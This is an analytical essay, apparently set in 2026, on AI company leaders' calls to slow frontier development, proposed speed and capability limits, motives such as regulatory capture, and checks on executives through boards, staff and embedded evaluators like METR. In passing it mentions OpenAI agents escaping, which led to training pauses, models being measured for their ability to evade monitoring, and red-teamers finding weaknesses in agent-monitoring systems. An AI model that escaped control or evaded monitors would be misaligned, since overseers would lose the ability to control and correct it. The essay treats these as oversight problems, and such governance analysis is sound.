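3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence alone doesn't slow it. The second step needs government support because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Without the third, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Amodei later noted some progress on the third step, as the White House had moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

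He had already asked for binding rules in June. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which used aviation regulation as a model. Under his proposal, outside testers would have to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block an unsafe release. In September he also demanded limits on the pace of AI development.

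In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without effective human control), and pacing the frontier. He wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

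The speed limit is the most novel of the five, and Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of it internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14 days seem to start when a new model finishes training. If the company can't use the model to help build its successor during that time, the delay matters more as development gets faster. A company that takes 60 days to build each generation would take 74, a modest slowdown. If AI cut the 60 days to 5, the total would be 19. Even with much faster research, the company could not complete more than 26 generations in a year. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic only slightly now and, as intended, restrain it mainly in a runaway acceleration.

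Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this view to justify Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", because it also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence. If even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, improving rivals' practices doesn't justify speeding them up. They agree on much of the legislation but disagree about how far good engineering can reduce the danger.

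### A limit on ability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that companies agree on a series of thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

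They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed the week before. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Pachocki made the proposal while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research were alarming many people in the industry.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the average of −ln *p* over a long text is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

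Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's proposal and in return published Anthropic's own loss figures, which AI companies rarely disclose. But he had three objections to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the details.

His first objection was that companies calculate loss after a model has been pretrained on large amounts of text but before it goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of ability that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

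Kaplan also warned that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. Finally, he objected that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

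He also proposed tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Anthropic and METR had already struggled to tell whether AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.97 or 2. Companies may therefore have to choose between a precise measure that misses much of the danger and a more relevant one that they can dispute indefinitely.

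### Whether the accident deterred anyone

Tan predicted that a serious but survivable accident would not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack is a weak test of this because it did little damage, but it had some effect. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and Amodei says the attack helped change his mind.

OpenAI's pause can be made to fit Tan's model. In the earlier example, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, losing is worth 0 (not −1, as in the two-company example), and building a system subtracts 0.1. If everyone concludes after an accident that all their systems have only a 40 percent chance of being safe, not 80 percent, a company with a rival will still deploy whenever winning is worth more than 0.25. But a company may also learn from an accident that its own system is less safe than its rival's. If its own has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's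 has an 80 percent chance, going first has an expected value of −2.1 and coming second −1.8, so the company should wait.

This matches what happened fairly well. OpenAI stopped training after its agents escaped, and stopped again after another escape. Amodei urged every frontier AI company to act as if the accident had happened to it, but none of OpenAI's rivals is known to have paused training in response. OpenAI went back to releasing more capable models within weeks.

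Progress had not obviously slowed by the autumn, either. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They might have improved even faster without the attack, but nobody can observe that. So far, the accident counts against the idea that warning shots have no effect at all, but it doesn't refute Tan's larger claim that competitors keep racing after one.

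### Alarm or relief

The simplest explanation for the calls to slow down is that what the leaders saw frightened them. The timing supports this for Amodei and Pachocki, who cited recent events as well as dangers they had described for years. Amodei's June essay also shows that, before the political uproar in September, he already wanted the government to have the power to block models.

A frightened leader may still be unwilling to slow down alone. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. OpenAI similarly argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. This reluctance would explain why only the first of Amodei's three steps was unilateral.

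But leaders could also want a slowdown to save money. If every company agreed to build more slowly, each could buy fewer new chips without falling behind, which would be attractive even if AI were perfectly safe. One way to distinguish the two motives would be to offer the companies a slowdown on condition that they spend the savings on safety research, which a leader who mainly wanted safety should accept.

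### Fear of harsher laws

Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. With the midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Companies would find embedded evaluators and a slower pace easier to accept than a ban.

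If this were the main motive, leaders would probably support weak federal rules that override stronger state ones. Amodei's November essay is evidence against that motive, because in it he opposed broad federal override and any weakening of liability. He also asked for speed limits when they had become more likely, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. His request is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the September statements.

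His company's lobbying makes his position less clear. In September, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In his essay the following month, Amodei may have been stating what he had wanted all along or responding to the criticism.

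### The charge of regulatory capture

Within a day of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him accusing companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He argues that market pressure and product liability already give them enough reason to be careful.

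Sacks has a point about who would gain from a slowdown. He describes the frontier as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, an item on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. An agreement between two market leaders to improve their products more slowly could harm customers, even if both say it is for safety. Sacks also thinks the fear has gone too far, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic".

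But Sacks's dare doesn't show whether a leader is sincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a leader who truly fears the technology will race if nobody binds his rivals. Sacks could reply that two companies with such a lead need only bind each other, though Google, SpaceXAI and Meta would then have a chance to catch up. Liability is also a weak deterrent, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

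Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, which he doesn't believe of Altman or Musk. His version of the charge is that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's treatment of its Responsible Scaling Policy supports him. He also objects to letting the industry design its own oversight, and cites the former regulator Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more with the powers it has. Amodei's November proposals partly address these objections, since they would put the rules into law and leave liability in place, but a company would still have written the first draft of those rules.

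A company can, in theory, profit from a rule that costs it money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company may gain by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs also rise. Suppose a law required each AI developer to spend $50 million a year on evaluations. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but 10 percent of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million. If the smaller company gave up and a fifth of its sales went to Anthropic, Anthropic would gain $100 million in revenue after spending $50 million on evaluations. Rules that apply only to the largest models would spare many small developers, but not a company trying to join the leaders.

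The form of a limit also affects which companies it favors. If every company must improve at the same slower rate, the leader stays ahead, whereas a fixed cap on ability lets the others catch up. Amodei, whose company was ahead according to Karpf, included limits on the rate of improvement among his principles, while Altman and Brockman asked for limits on ability. Each proposal would suit the company that made it. This pattern is only suggestive, because Amodei's fifth principle might include either kind of limit, and unreleased models make it hard to know which company is ahead.

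### Conduct that would tell the explanations apart

A single leader may have all of these motives, but each predicts something the others predict less strongly or not at all.

| Explanation | Conduct it predicts | Conduct so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Giving up revenue or a lead alone, even without a recent accident | OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day limit and later stopped general releases of new advanced models |
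| Relief from the race | Accepting limits with inspectors and penalties that bind everyone | Amodei asked for legislation; Altman and Brockman named no inspector or penalty |
| Fear of harsher laws | Lobbying for weak federal rules that override state laws | Anthropic circulated a bill that would have overridden some state laws, then Amodei opposed broad override |
| Advantage over rivals | Backing rules that one's own company already meets, and resisting those that would cost it its lead | Amodei wants to require tests that Anthropic already runs, but Kaplan exposed a loophole that his own company could have used |

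Both companies took some steps without an antitrust waiver, which is more than Sacks's dare implied they would do. Most of those steps were short or easy to reverse, and two of OpenAI's followed accidents that it had to deal with anyway. Musk and Hassabis are harder to judge because they endorsed the essay without announcing any comparable sacrifice that day. A leader can repeat such an endorsement five days or five months after a White House meeting without giving anything up.

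Companies could make their intentions clearer without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department lets businesses ask in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic submitted a specific pacing agreement and the department objected, they could show that antitrust law stood in their way. If they never asked, Sacks's suspicion would look more plausible.

Anthropic's halt to general releases, announced on 30 November, may be a better test. The halt will be easy to keep while Claude remains competitive. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model and customers begin to leave, Amodei will have to choose between the halt and Anthropic's position at the frontier.

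## Boards, staff and outside evaluators as checks on the chief executive

Anthropic's leaders can lift their halt on new releases whenever they choose, so how long it lasts may depend on who can challenge them. Leaders could ask for advice and weigh it carefully without being forced to, but research suggests that power makes people less likely to do so.

### Power and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards an adviser's. Someone who guesses $100, sees an adviser's guess of $200 and settles on $120 has given the advice a weight of 0.2.

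In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars from photographs. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Everyone then saw estimates described as another participant's, which were actually the correct answers rounded to the nearest dollar. People who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

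In another experiment, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities, with advice of varying quality from earlier participants. The powerful group again gave advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Its final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the evidence that power made people less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it made them discount advice.

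The researchers also surveyed 208 workers, who rated their own power at work. About four coworkers of each worker rated how open that person was to advice. Workers who reported more power were rated slightly less open to advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as gender and how good a leader the coworkers thought the person was.

None of the participants ran a company, and writing about power for two minutes is not much like having it for ten years. The differences were also modest, since even people who had just recalled being powerless moved only about a quarter of the way towards the right answer. But a chief executive can also dismiss most of the people who advise him. Anyone trying to restrain him needs information he doesn't control and a way to stop him.

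### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had the legal authority to do this because they sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission, not to investors.

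OpenAI's board had struggled to get reliable information. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, he told the board that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that the panel had approved only one.

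Sutskever described his part under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and sent it to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the directors were not obviously Altman's friends.

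Altman's removal lasted five days. The directors gave the staff and the public almost no explanation for it. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. He later testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

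The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. If the summary is right, the crisis doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. But directors who can't trust what they are told about safety reviews would struggle to recognise such a model.

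OpenAI's directors have since gained the power to halt the release of a model through a safety and security committee, under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. In September 2026 an OpenAI manager, Saachi Jain, rather than the committee, explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision doesn't show whether the committee would overrule Altman.

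### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, which would normally let them choose the directors who oversee them. To prevent this, the company lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees select their own successors, choose some of the directors. The trust began with one seat and gained more over time. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority of the board. A board with that majority could dismiss Amodei even if the other founders objected.

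The trust has less power over particular models. It can't stop Anthropic from changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its only veto under that policy applies when the company justifies a risky model by pointing to its competitors.

The trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and says that in the trust's position he would at least request one next time. METR still reviewed parts of that report at Anthropic's invitation. The trust's power would matter more if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers.

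The trust is not known to have overruled Amodei. It may have influenced him in private, or he may never have proposed anything it opposed. If it tried to remove him, it could face a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced. Anthropic's employees now own shares in a company worth well over $1 trillion, and many joined because they trusted its founders. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

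### Leaving and speaking up

OpenAI's employees forced out most of a board that had full legal authority over the company, which suggests that staff can be a stronger check than directors. In that case, however, the employees used their power to get the chief executive reinstated.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who think their organisation is going wrong can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers think it is reckless and 10 of them resign, the critics' share of the remaining staff falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. Umoh applies this choice to AI researchers, and adds that the longer someone helps to build a system, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish for absolution.

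In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The employees had asked their own employer for something specific that it could give them at little cost. Google dropped the weapons promise less than seven years later.

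Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly agreed with him.

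Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Someone who didn't believe the warning would have been much less likely to give up the shares, so his departure is good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that he was right, since Anthropic's many other researchers saw similar things and stayed, though their shares gave them a reason to.

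Coxon's resignation did not stop any training run, but his post had more than 115 million views by the following day. Four days after the post, Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay. Pachocki had already raised the alarm at OpenAI, and Amodei had been asking for binding rules since June, so Coxon may have affected the essay's timing more than its contents.

Companies and the law also affect what departing employees can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters revealed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who warn officials or managers of a catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing safety risks. Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not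 qualify, and the law does not cover posts on social media.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have signed. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the statement asks the American government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

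The signatories therefore want the world to have the option of slowing down, but they don't ask anyone to use it. Their statement sets no date or level of ability at which development should slow, and doesn't specify who would decide. The signatories also ask nothing of their own employers, and none of them promises to stop work if the government does nothing. These omissions probably helped attract signatures, because someone who thinks a slowdown is years away can agree that the tools for it should exist.

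Managers, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, signed the statement along with their staff. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A statement that a company helped write is unlikely to require much of it. This one is better understood as the industry's request to the government than as employees' pressure on their bosses.

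The statement could help the companies coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would cooperate if it expected the others to, it is useful for researchers at rival companies to know that they share a fear. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government, though the statement does not ask for this.

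The same employees could apply more pressure if, for example, 500 of them promised not to work on a model that failed a named safety test. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a threat to leave together can change a company's decision within days. But they had a job offer from Microsoft, and researchers who left over safety would have fewer places to go because the other leading companies face the same competitive pressure.

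### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Directors and employees depend on the company for information or pay. Embedded evaluators are supposed to depend on it for neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic wants evaluators to own none of its shares. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

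METR's six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms of publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

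These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. METR disclosed in its summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had been able to edit the text. Anthropic also had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not use it. METR's largest investigation so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms.

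| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, and did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Scores of unreleased models, training data and interviews with staff | Could redact anything not public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
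| Embedded team, announced in October | Internal tools and offices, much as Anthropic's risk staff have | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories |

### What METR found

In May, before it gained this access, METR (2026) wrote that the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants and its questions were badly framed.

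The next risk report, in August, put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, whose own calculation had given 1.97, said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

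The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty and so understated how close Anthropic might be to its own threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect, as METR did, that the company might already have crossed it. An outsider can find this kind of omission only by reading both versions.

METR's estimate for October, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, is also uncertain. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and called that figure subjective.

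Readers can't check how METR narrowed this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. Publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous, but Anthropic would also lose its lead, so readers can't tell from the redactions whether the company was protecting the public or its business. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

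Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the complete version. An official with a duty of confidentiality could read the full text without publishing it.

METR's review may have had some effect. On 10 November, five days after METR published it, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already told investors earlier that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic had seen METR's work before publication, so METR could have influenced both announcements or neither.

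### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and is too close to the companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

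METR's published criticism in May and November is evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. Its finances also give it some room to disagree, since METR's *Updates* lists funding commitments of about $71 million over six months of 2026. But it depends on the companies for access, and a reviewer who expects to be invited back may soften criticism without noticing. Outsiders also cannot see any criticism that METR decided to leave out.

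Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close a bank, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, although doing so would now look bad. Publication also takes time. METR's conclusions about the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If progress is twice as fast as before, as much happened in those weeks as used to happen in seven months. The embedded team could shorten the delay, but only a regulator, the board or the chief executive could act on what it finds.

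### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November 2026. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, so it may be unable to pursue a problem that falls outside it. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. "Confidential" could cover a great deal, so these terms look looser than the narrow categories Anthropic agreed with METR. But four assessors with different methods are less likely than one to miss a problem, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss all four as mistaken.

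Outsiders had already found faults at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. This work is useful even if the evaluators have no authority, because a company that wants its monitoring to work will fix the weaknesses they find, but evaluators need more power when they find something the company would rather not fix.

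### Where one person has the votes

These checks are weakest at companies that a founder controls. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceXAI, which gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, when it was still xAI. By signing the White House accord in September, both companies promised to work with independent auditors. Neither is known to have given outsiders a role like METR's at Anthropic, though METR lists Meta among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

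Hassabis tried to build a separate check at DeepMind. For years he and his colleagues negotiated with Google for a legal structure that would have given the laboratory more independence, partly because they did not think one company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis still answers to superiors at Alphabet, who may as easily press him to move faster as to slow down.

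DeepSeek has no known outside evaluators either, but Liang answers to a government that can keep a product off the market. Since 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Officials mainly check the chatbots' answers, particularly about politics, so this process might not catch a model that could escape human control.

At Meta, the staff may have more influence over Zuckerberg than the directors do. He can outvote every other shareholder, but he has spent heavily to recruit researchers and can't make them stay. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.
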